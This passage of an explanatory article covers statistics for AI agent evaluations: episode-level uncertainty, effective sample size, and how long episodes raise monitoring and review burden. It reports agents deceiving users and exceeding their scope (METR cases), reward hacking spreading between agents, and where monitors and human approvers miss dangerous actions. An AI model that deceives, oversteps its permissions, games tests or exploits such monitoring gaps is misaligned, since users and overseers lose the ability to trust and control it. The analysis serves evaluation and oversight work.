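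Proportions within METR's list can also mislead. Agents both exceeded their scope and deceived someone in 25 of the 44 cases, or 57%. The share among all incidents could be much lower, because METR picked many of the cases for being interesting, which favors cases involving deception.

The list is more useful as evidence of what agents can do, since a single well-documented case may be enough to show that. Five of the cases involved steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to end up on the list.

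## How uncertain is a rate when a few episodes carry most of the actions?

Even with a sensible denominator, a failure rate is an estimate, and repeating the test would give a somewhat different one. The *standard error* is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless testing would give. In the 100-episode example, the per-action rate of 1.26% has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points if each action counts as a separate observation, and 0.50 percentage points if each episode does. The second figure is much more realistic, but it may still be too low because one episode contains half of the actions.

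### Why actions in one episode are not independent

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Actions in the same episode aren't independent, because they share a task, a conversation and whatever the agent has come to believe. If 45 failures all come from one mistaken belief about permission, they provide little more evidence about the agent than one or two failures would.

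The *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), measures how alike the observations in a group are. It is 0 if actions from the same episode are no more alike than actions from different ones, and 1 if all the actions in an episode have the same outcome. If every episode has m actions, each episode is worth this many independent actions:

**m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Even a small correlation between actions in the same episode greatly reduces the information a long episode provides about the rate. With a correlation ρ of 0.02, an episode of 20 actions provides as much information as 14.5 independent actions, but an episode of 2,000 provides only as much as 49. The limit for an episode of any length is 1/ρ, or 50 independent actions.

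*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this reasoning to tests of language models, before most of the work on agents. Many of those tests ask several questions about the same passage. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error tripled when Miller treated each passage, rather than each question, as the unit. The increase was 10% for RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from each test's data. *evalci* (2026) implements these methods in a software library for model tests and notes that "every routine it implements is decades old."

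Some agent researchers now treat the episode as the unit of analysis. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), for instance, does not treat steps as independent, because steps within an episode are correlated over time.

### The effective number of episodes

The *effective number of episodes* is how many equally long episodes would carry the same information as the unequal ones observed. With Lᵢ as the length of episode i, it is:

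**(ΣLᵢ)² / ΣLᵢ²**

The formula follows from three steps:

1. The per-action rate is a weighted average of the episodes' own failure rates, and each episode's weight is its share of all the actions, Lᵢ/ΣLᵢ.
2. If those rates vary independently with the same variance σ², the weighted average has a variance of σ² × ΣLᵢ²/(ΣLᵢ)².
3. The average of k equally long episodes has a variance of σ²/k. The two variances are equal when k is (ΣLᵢ)²/ΣLᵢ².

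In the example, the sum of the lengths is 3,980, and its square is 15,840,400. The sum of the squared lengths is 99 × 20² + 2,000², or 4,039,600. Dividing the squared sum by the sum of squares gives 3.9, so the 100 episodes carry about as much information on the per-action rate as four episodes of equal length.

Without the long episode, the effective number of episodes would be 99. Adding it can leave us less certain because it changes the quantity we are estimating. Half of the per-action rate now depends on how the agent behaves in very long episodes, and the tester has seen only one of those.

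The effective number also equals n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of length divided by its mean. The earlier estimate of CV for Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions was 4.4, so 100 sessions are equivalent to about five of equal length, and all 4,265 are equivalent to about 210.

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that differences between episodes matter far more than chance within them. It also ignores the failures, so the effective number in the example would be 3.9 whether the long episode had 45 failures or none. If every action carried the same independent risk, unequal lengths would not add uncertainty. The effective number is most useful as an early warning, since a tester can calculate it before grading anything.

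### Two standard errors for the same rate

If all N = 3,980 actions were independent, the standard error of the rate p = 1.256% would be √(p(1 − p)/N), or 0.18 percentage points.

Treating episodes as the unit requires a different formula. The per-action rate, R, is what survey statisticians call a *ratio estimator*, because both its numerator (failures) and its denominator (actions) would change in a new sample. Its standard error is approximately:

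**√Σ(Fᵢ − R × Lᵢ)² / ΣLᵢ**

Fᵢ is the number of failures in episode i, and R × Lᵢ is the number expected at the overall rate. Miller's formula for clustered data gives the same result when each episode is a cluster.

| Episodes | Expected failures in each | Actual failures in each | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 short, no failure | 0.25 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 5 short, one failure | 0.25 | 1 | 2.8 |
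| 1 long | 25.1 | 45 | 395.0 |

The squared differences add up to 403.7. Dividing the square root, 20.1, by 3,980 actions gives a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. The long episode supplies 98% of the sum, so it almost entirely determines the standard error.

Treating actions rather than episodes as independent can change the conclusion. In the earlier comparison, the first agent had a per-action rate of 1.26% and the second had 0.5%. If actions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 700 comparisons. If only episodes were independent, it would arise about once in seven, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a real difference.

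### Resampling whole episodes

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For episodes, it works like this:

1. Write each episode's number of actions and number of failures on a card.
2. Draw 100 cards at random, returning each card before the next draw. Some episodes will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Add up the failures on the drawn cards and divide by the total actions.
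4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the resulting rates. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Resampling single actions instead of whole episodes would make the rate look more certain than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that resampling correlated rows one by one understates the variance, just as row-level tests do. The individual judgments for one set of 670 model answers to 52 prompts were no longer available to resample, so the paper calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations. That made the interval roughly 3.6 times as wide as treating all 670 answers as independent would have.

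In the example, each draw has a 99% chance of missing the long episode, so 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the resamples omit it entirely. The results fall into groups according to how many copies of it they contain:

| Copies of the long episode | Share of resamples | Typical per-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 1.26% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 1.59% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | about 1.8% |

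The middle 95% of the resampled rates run from 0.10% to 1.80%. The usual shortcut, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.27% to 2.25%. It assumes that the possible rates follow a bell curve around 1.26%. Such a curve would put 28% of them between 0.6% and 1.1%, but almost no resample falls in that range.

The bootstrap interval isn't trustworthy here either. Every long episode in every resample is a copy of the same one, with the same 45 failures. The agent's next long episode could have 500 failures, or none, but the resamples include no long episode like that. A histogram of the resampled rates is more informative than either interval, because its separate peaks show that the estimated rate depends on one episode.

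A bootstrap interval also reflects only the uncertainty from whatever is resampled. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), on detecting attacks against agents that operate a computer, drew 20 test episodes with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all the steps of each episode. It notes that the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training the detector, splitting the data and choosing the diagnostic.

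### An applied case with 32 episodes

In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the episode bootstrap to look for signs that an episode would fail. They studied 32 episodes in which SWE-agent tried to repair software, half of them successful. A language model labeled what the agent was doing at each point, producing 2,289 labels. One label, "reflecting," marks places where the agent examines its own work or mistakes.

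In the last three turns, reflecting made up 9.5% of the labels in failed episodes and 2.8% in successful ones. Gao and colleagues resampled whole episodes 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points for the difference. The interval is wide because each group has only 16 episodes, and more labels per episode don't change that. It is still more reliable than the interval in the 100-episode example, because counting only the last three turns stops a long episode from supplying most of the labels.

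The finding is tentative, and the paper calls it exploratory. Reflection's share of the whole episode hardly differed between the groups (9.1% and 9.8%). A third measure was whether the agent ever checked its work against a reference, and the interval for the difference between groups ran from −50 to +19 points. When researchers try several measures, one may stand out by luck. Gao and colleagues also found that the agent recognized it couldn't verify its work and submitted anyway in 4 of 16 failed episodes and 1 of 16 successful ones. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

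The interval also does not account for labeling errors. In a separate check on 36 quotations, three language models assigned the same broad category as a human 72% to 83% of the time.

### Leaving out one episode at a time

A simpler check is to remove each episode in turn and recalculate the rate. The change in the rate is that episode's *influence*. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb wrote software that does this for whole clusters, which they regard as the key unit of observation in clustered data (*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, 2022).

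| Episode left out | Per-action rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.256% | – |
| A short one with no failure | 1.263% | +0.006 |
| A short one with a failure | 1.237% | −0.019 |
| The long one | 0.253% | −1.004 |

The long episode influences the result more than 50 times as much as any other episode. This comparison tests how much the result depends on that episode, but it does not determine whether a published rate should exclude it.

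The same changes also give the *jackknife* standard error, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1.0 percentage point, twice the 0.50 from the ratio formula. The standard deviation of the bootstrap results is 0.59. For the 99 short episodes alone, all three methods give about 0.11, so a large disagreement between them is a sign that one episode dominates.

*AgentPulse* (2026), which scores agents from several kinds of public data, reports a more reassuring result. Dropping any one of 50 agents changed each reported correlation by at most 0.05.

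### Why some averages settle slowly

Quadrupling the number of episodes normally halves the standard error, but this depends on episode lengths having a finite variance. If lengths follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent a of 2 or less, the variance is infinite. The sample variance then never settles, because sooner or later an episode arrives that is far longer than all the earlier ones.

If a is between 1 and 2 and episodes differ in how often they fail, the error in the per-action rate shrinks in proportion to n^(1/a − 1) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes eight times as many episodes when a is 1.5, and 64 times as many when a is 1.2.

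Standard errors that treat clusters as the unit can fail when a few clusters hold much of the data. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference*, studied economic data grouped by American state, where a few large states supply much of the sample. In one survey, California had 629 of 4,808 people. They simulated 50 clusters of very unequal size and ran a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. The test rejected it 9.5% of the time with an exponent of 4, 14% with an exponent of 2 and 27% with an exponent of 1. The jackknife rejected it at most 11% of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to work either.

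*PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026), a paper on trade between countries, explains that when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because of one enormous term, and that grouping the data doesn't remove that term.

Sasaki and Wang's remedy is to give each cluster the same weight, which reduced the 27% to 7%. For agents, that replaces the per-action rate with the average episode rate. In the example, this average is 0.27% with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, which is fairly precise but doesn't estimate the per-action rate. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) describes an alternative that keeps the original estimate, for anyone who needs the per-action rate.

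Two percentiles of Claude Code's turn times aren't enough to tell whether the lengths of agent episodes have infinite variance. The Pareto curve fitted to them earlier had an exponent of 1.5, which would imply infinite variance, but a lognormal through the same percentiles has a finite variance. A step cap also makes the variance finite, since no episode can exceed it. But if the cap is a hundred times the usual length, as in the example, a test of ordinary size will behave much as if there were no cap.

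### When no episode fails

A test with no failures has an estimated failure rate of zero, and the bootstrap cannot show how uncertain that estimate is because every resample also has a rate of zero. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests language models that grade agents, switches to exact intervals whenever an observed proportion is 0 or 1.

The *rule of three* is a quick version of such an interval. If n independent episodes contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the per-episode failure rate p is about 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of n clean episodes, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses the rule to plan its sample. Claiming that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without damage.

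The upper limit on a rate depends heavily on what counts as one observation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on a method for evaluating AI systems, found no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Dividing the same components more finely gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components and calls the finer count descriptive.

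If none of the 100 episodes in the example had contained a failure, 3/3,980 would give an upper limit of 0.08% per action, but only if actions were independent. Counting episodes instead gives a limit of about 3% per episode for short ones. For long episodes, the tester has seen only one clean example, which is very little evidence about the next because the 95% upper limit is still 95%.

Small safety tests also leave rates uncertain. The five AISI models with no unsanctioned actions had about nine runs each, so the exact upper limit on each model's rate is around 28%. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. If we treat the task as the unit, an agent that never broke a rule in those runs could still break one on up to 11% of similar tasks. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic harm.

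When failures are rare enough, a test with no failures provides almost no evidence of safety. An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 97% chance of completing 300 without a failure, compared with 100% for an agent that never fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which observing zero harms can't be informative evidence of safety. A stricter definition of harm can help, because it makes the event being counted more common.

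All of these limits assume that episodes are independent and that the test resembles later use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates similar guarantees for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that audits don't test such assumptions and that changing them can change the guarantee substantially.

### When episodes are not independent either

Testers often run the same task several times, and those attempts resemble one another. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, the intraclass correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.48. At that level, five attempts provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more attempts cannot raise that figure above 2.1. *ClawsBench* therefore averages the attempts at each task and resamples tasks to estimate uncertainty, and it does the same for its rate of unsafe actions.

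Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. They divide the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and T attempts at each, it is:

**σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)**

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the σ_w² term. In the paper's example, with a total of 400 runs and tasks that differ a good deal, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. But another formula in the same paper divides by the total number of attempts. This treats repeated attempts at a task as independent and makes the interval too narrow, an error Miller warns against.

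Repeated runs are still useful because a single run can mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Each setup's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. For a setup that solved 34.4% of the tasks, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Drawing 500 new tasks for each run would have raised it to about 2.1, so for that setup the choice of tasks would have added about as much variance as the randomness between runs on the same tasks.

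Tasks can be related too. METR's newer public data set has 24,008 runs, but they come from 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Zhao resampled the families. The older data set isn't an independent check on the newer one, because the two share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling scenarios first, then the settings within each scenario, then the runs within each setting.

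The hardest case is when agents influence one another. In the AISI incident, some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such influence in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test and could see the latest code of six neighbors. Cheating meant passing the faulty test with a trick the instructions forbade. Vaid planted one always-cheating agent in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

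The experiment produced 9,167 submissions, but one early cheat could affect many later submissions, so the number of independent observations is closer to 12, the number of networks. It may be even lower, because the networks used only two problems, and nobody cheated in the 3,055 submissions on the second. The error bars in Vaid's charts treat each agent as a separate observation, so they are probably too narrow for the network results. Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to compare two network layouts, in which 34% and 26% of agents cheated.

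A separate experiment with isolated agents supports the main finding, so the finding doesn't depend on those error bars. In that experiment, showing agents one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) accounts for interactions between agents by resampling whole simulations first and then the agents within them. Limited resources allowed only one simulation for most of its tests, so in those it resampled only agents. The resulting intervals reflect variation between agents but not between simulations.

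### What more episodes can fix

Adding episodes makes the rate less uncertain, provided that more long ones are included. With 1,000 episodes in the same mix, the example would have ten long episodes and about 39 effective episodes. The standard error would fall to around 0.16 points if failures were spread as before, and one resample in 23,000 would omit every long episode.

It may be more efficient to run long tasks on purpose and estimate the failure rates of long and short episodes separately. The tester then needs to know how common long episodes are in real use. Finding one long episode in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the tester knew both failure rates exactly, that uncertainty would allow a per-action rate from 0.3% to almost 2%. The tester can narrow the range for the share with logs of ordinary use, without grading failures.

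Extra episodes help much less if they repeat the same few tasks or if the agents can affect one another. They don't correct a biased measurement. If a grader misses half of the failures, or a step cap cuts episodes off at 100 actions, another 10,000 episodes will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

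## How do long episodes change the amount of monitoring needed?

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks an agent's activity and flags anything suspicious. The *monitoring burden* is the computing, alerts and human review needed to monitor a given amount of activity. This burden depends more on the number of actions than on the number of episodes, so one 2,000-action episode can take as much work to monitor as 100 episodes of 20 actions each, and far more if the monitor rereads the episode as it grows.

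### What does a monitor review?

Some monitors judge one action at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a tool call before it runs, in place of a human. The classifier also reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier calls for context.

Other monitors judge a window of several consecutive actions, which requires fewer reviews. A third kind judges the whole episode, either once at the end or repeatedly while it runs.

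OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the main argument for looking beyond single actions. When an agent works for hours, days or weeks, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the whole episode and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. In replays of a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI published no false alarm rate. The monitor's first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

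### Small error rates and many actions

A *false alarm* is a flag on a harmless action or episode. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode follows the compounding formula used earlier for failures. The chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2%, for 20 actions and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%, for 2,000 actions.

| False alarm rate per action | Chance in 20 actions | Chance in 200 actions | Chance in 2,000 actions | Average number in 2,000 actions |
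|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% | 2 |
| 0.4% | 8% | 55% | almost 100% | 8 |

To keep the chance at 2% for a 2,000-action episode, the monitor would need a rate of one in 100,000 actions.

The chances in the table are calculated as if false alarms were independent. But a monitor that flags a harmless command will probably flag it again when the agent repeats it. The average number of false alarms would be the same, but they would occur in fewer episodes, so the chance that an episode has at least one would be lower than the table shows.

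How much a false alarm disrupts an episode depends on how the system responds. If every false alarm ended the episode, only 14% of harmless 2,000-action episodes would finish at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, and almost none would at 0.4%. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instead prompts the agent to look for a safer approach. It calls in a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is available.

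A fixed limit of 20 alarms per session affects long sessions more. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a harmless session of 2,000 calls has about a one in 4,000 chance of reaching the limit, while one of 5,000 calls has roughly an even chance.

### Error rates for auto mode

The 0.4% in the table is Anthropic's published rate for auto mode, in which a fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls and a slower check then clears most of them. If those rates applied to every call in a harmless 2,000-call session, the slower check would run about 170 times and block eight calls. Real sessions should have fewer slow checks and blocks, because calls that Claude Code treats as low-risk, such as reading a file, skip the classifier.

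Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from later tests, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test.

| Test of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% | – |
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | – | 17% |
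| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | – | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | – | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% |
| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks (BestHub) | 19.8% | 81% |

The tests used different versions and different kinds of danger, so the rows don't show a trend. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%.

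The false alarm rate in the stress test was 19.8%, about 50 times Anthropic's. At that rate, even a 20-action episode would almost certainly have a false alarm. Unclear instructions could therefore increase the number of alerts more than a tenfold increase in length would. The published totals imply that 51 of the 115 dangerous actions that auto mode missed in that test never reached the classifier, so an error rate for the classifier alone would leave them out.

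Repeated failures make a bad episode easier to detect, but they also make harm harder to prevent because the monitor has more chances to miss a failure. If a monitor had a 17% chance of missing each of the 45 failures in the made-up long episode, it would almost certainly catch at least one and flag the episode, but it would also miss about eight. A short episode with one failure would have a 17% chance of escaping notice altogether.

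This also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A monitor that makes this mistake once may repeat it throughout an episode and miss far more than eight failures.

Asking a person to approve each action works worse as a session goes on. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In a session with 2,000 requests, all but the first 50 would come in that later stage.

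The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have had less reason to be careful. But ordinary users approve 97% of requests, so people probably don't study each one at work either.

Automated review also makes long episodes more common. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Each remaining human check therefore covers much more activity.

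### Do longer windows help?

A monitor uses less compute when it reviews several actions together, but it may be less accurate if it has to approve them before they run. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested this with six language models as monitors. Each monitor read plans of one, two, three, five or eight actions and accepted or rejected each plan before any of its actions ran.

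Han and colleagues made the plans in pairs, one correct and the other identical except for a wrong final action, such as exchanging an item for one the customer hadn't requested. Comparing a pair at different lengths isolates the effect of the window, because the error and the task stay the same. The table gives results for online-shop customer service, using the study's main monitor and the one that did best on single actions.

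| Actions per window | Llama-3.3-70B: errors caught | Llama-3.3-70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors caught | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

With a window of eight actions, Claude Opus 4.8 caught every error by rejecting every plan. Han and colleagues therefore score each monitor by subtracting the share of correct plans it rejects from the share of errors it catches, so a monitor that rejects everything scores zero. All six monitors scored highest with windows of one or two actions, both in the shop and in a second setting where agents used several apps.

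The main reason seems to be that none of the actions in a window had run yet, so the monitor didn't have the results of the earlier ones. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama's false rejection rate for eight-action windows fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. The finding therefore applies mainly to approving batches of actions in advance. A monitor that reads completed actions along with their results may work better on long windows.

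Monitoring uses fewer tokens with longer windows. Each review used about 655 tokens of fixed text plus 135 per action, so reviewing a 2,000-action episode would take about 1.58 million tokens with one-action windows, 925,000 with two-action windows and 434,000 with eight-action windows.

But a rejected window holds up every action in it. At Llama's rates, a harmless 2,000-action episode would have 194 rejections with windows of two actions, holding up 388 actions. With windows of eight, it would have only a fifth more rejections, 234, but they would hold up 1,870 actions, almost five times as many.

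Those totals are probably too high for real work, because every window in the test ended with an action that changed data, while agents spend much of their time on harmless lookups. The shop test had only 31 correct plans, so Llama's 19.4% is six rejections.

### Alerts, flagged episodes and human reviews

An *alert* is one flag from the monitor. A *flagged episode* has at least one alert, and a *human review* is one occasion when a person examines the evidence. A single review can cover dozens of alerts.

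Suppose a monitor checks the 100-episode example, catches all 50 failures and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless actions. On average, the results would be:

| What is counted | Total | From the long episode |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 54 | 47 |
| Flagged episodes | 8 | 1 |
| Actions in flagged episodes | 2,140 | 2,000 |

An operator could report the same work as 54 alerts or as eight flagged episodes. Counting episodes makes the reviewing burden look almost seven times smaller. Grouping alerts by episode does save effort if one explanation covers all 47 alerts in the long episode, but it saves little if the reviewer has to read each flagged episode in full, because the long one contains 94% of the text.

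Grouping alerts by episode also changes how accurate the monitor appears. About 93% of alerts are correct (50 of 54), but only 75% of flagged episodes contain a failure (six of eight). Without the long episode, about 72% of alerts would be correct.

Published figures are often grouped by session. At the software company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. This is close to what false alarms alone would produce at a rate of 0.4% per call. At that rate, a session of 25 calls, the median length in Zhu and colleagues' data, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The match is partly luck, because the Gusto figure includes correct blocks and many calls skip the classifier. The 10% figure also doesn't show whether a typical affected session had one blocked action or 15.

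A rate among flagged episodes can also mislead. In sessions flagged by its safety system, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. If the system flagged more minor problems in auto mode sessions, the auto mode rate would fall even if auto mode prevented no additional harm.

### Sampling episodes or actions

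An operator who can't review everything can sample either episodes or actions. A random sample of 10 of the 100 episodes has a 90% chance of missing the long one. If the operator instead samples 40 of the 3,980 actions at random, the chance of missing the long episode is less than one in a trillion, because it contains about half of all actions.

The two plans require very different amounts of reading. Ten episodes usually contain 200 actions, but they contain 2,180 if they include the long one, so the average is 398. For a fairer comparison, the table also includes a plan that samples 398 random actions. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer recognizes every failure in the sample.

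| Plan | Average actions read | Chance of including the long episode | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of finding one in a short episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random episodes | 398 | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| 40 random actions | 40 | almost 100% | 40% | 5% |
| 398 random actions | 398 | almost 100% | over 99% | 41% |

For the same amount of reading, sampling actions finds failures in short episodes about as well as sampling episodes does, and it finds failures in the long episode far better. The sample of 40 actions nearly always includes some from the long episode but usually contains no failure, because only 45 of that episode's 2,000 actions are failures.

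A reviewer who samples individual actions may not recognize a failure out of context. Closing a building permit looks routine unless the reviewer knows that an inspection is outstanding. If the reviewer has to read everything that came before each sampled action, they read about 2,100 actions instead of 40, most of them in the long episode, which is more work than reading 10 random episodes.

One compromise is to sample short and long episodes separately. The reviewer could read 10 short episodes in full and ten 20-action stretches from the long one, for 400 actions in total. If the long episode's failures were spread fairly evenly, the stretches would almost certainly include at least one failure. If all 45 failures came in a single burst, the chance of including one would be just under 30%.

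The stretches should come from every part of the episode. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, so a sample of only the early actions could miss the riskiest part. To estimate an overall failure rate, the operator has to weight the results, because this plan includes more long episodes than random selection would.

### Waiting until the episode ends

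Reviewing an episode after it ends gives the monitor all the context, but early actions wait longer for review as episodes get longer. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, which is quick for a ten-minute job.

Suppose an agent takes one action a minute. A 20-action episode that fails halfway through reaches the monitor within 40 minutes of the failure. The 2,000-action episode lasts 33 hours. If its first failure comes at action 400, the review comes about 27 hours later, when the other 44 failures have already happened. The hacking exercises behind Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so delays of this size are realistic.

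Reviewing the episode every 100 actions would catch the first failure within 100 actions. If the later failures were evenly spread, the agent would fail at most about three more times before that review. But the monitor may need to reread everything so far each time. Its 20 reviews would then cover 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 2,000 actions, for a total of 21,000, more than ten times as many as a single review at the end.

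If the monitor reread the whole episode so far after every action, it would read about two million actions in the long episode, counting repeats, and about 21,000 in all 99 short episodes combined. The long episode would account for 99% of the monitor's reading, even though it contains half of the actions. Reusing earlier computation, as Anthropic does between the two stages of auto mode, can reduce the processing required.

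One practical arrangement is to check individual actions before they run, review recent activity at intervals, and read the whole episode at the end. The earlier checks limit the damage, and the final review can catch problems that appear only across the full sequence of actions.

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. When Anthropic tested monitors on its three main incidents, the auto mode classifiers would have blocked two, and new monitors that review the agent's reasoning afterwards would also have caught two. Three incidents are too few to say which approach is better.

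### How much do companies and institutes review?

Very few cases may reach human reviewers. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring system had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none reached the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct.

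That is about seven conversations a day, which a small team can examine. If there had been 20 million trajectories with 20 actions each, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action would have produced 400,000 false alarms, or more than 2,600 a day. A system on this scale needs either a far lower false alarm rate or further automated checks before anyone sees an alert.

The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but people tend to report what is easy to notice.

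OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), an October update, describes four automated layers that come before the human response: probes that examine the model's internal activity, a model that reviews its work, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Layers like these let an operator run checks that need little compute on all traffic and use those that need more on only a small part of it.

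Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for further incidents also relied on a first stage that used little compute, which sent 9.2 million (1.9%) on for closer review. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 0.1% of those, people would have had to examine about 9,200 false alarms. At the same error rate, using the second stage on the whole collection would have produced about 481,000.

A filter like this probably saves less reading than the 1.9% suggests, because a long transcript is more likely to contain what the filter looks for. In the 100-episode example, a filter that flags 0.1% of actions would, on average, send 2.8% of episodes but 44% of all actions to the second stage. Anthropic's count of transcripts doesn't show how much of the text went to the second stage.

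AISI's rescan of its 40,000 older transcripts is much smaller, but reviewing its four million messages at ten seconds each would still take one person about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 122 runs in the July test would add 0.3% to the number of transcripts but 5% to the number of messages. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI plans to add real-time monitoring to future tests, so some of this work would happen during the runs.

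Reviewing old logs can also be expensive. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes of data. If the investigation took 30 days, it would cost $15 million, or $300 per terabyte. At a fixed price per terabyte, an episode with 100 times as much text costs 100 times as much to review.

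## What should a report show so that one episode cannot mislead its readers?

In the 100-episode example, one episode accounts for half of the actions and 90% of the failures. The failure rate per action is 1.26% with that episode and 0.25% without it. A tester can keep the episode, exclude it, limit its weight or report it separately. Reporting it separately is usually best, but each of the other options is right in some circumstances.

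### What to do with an extreme episode

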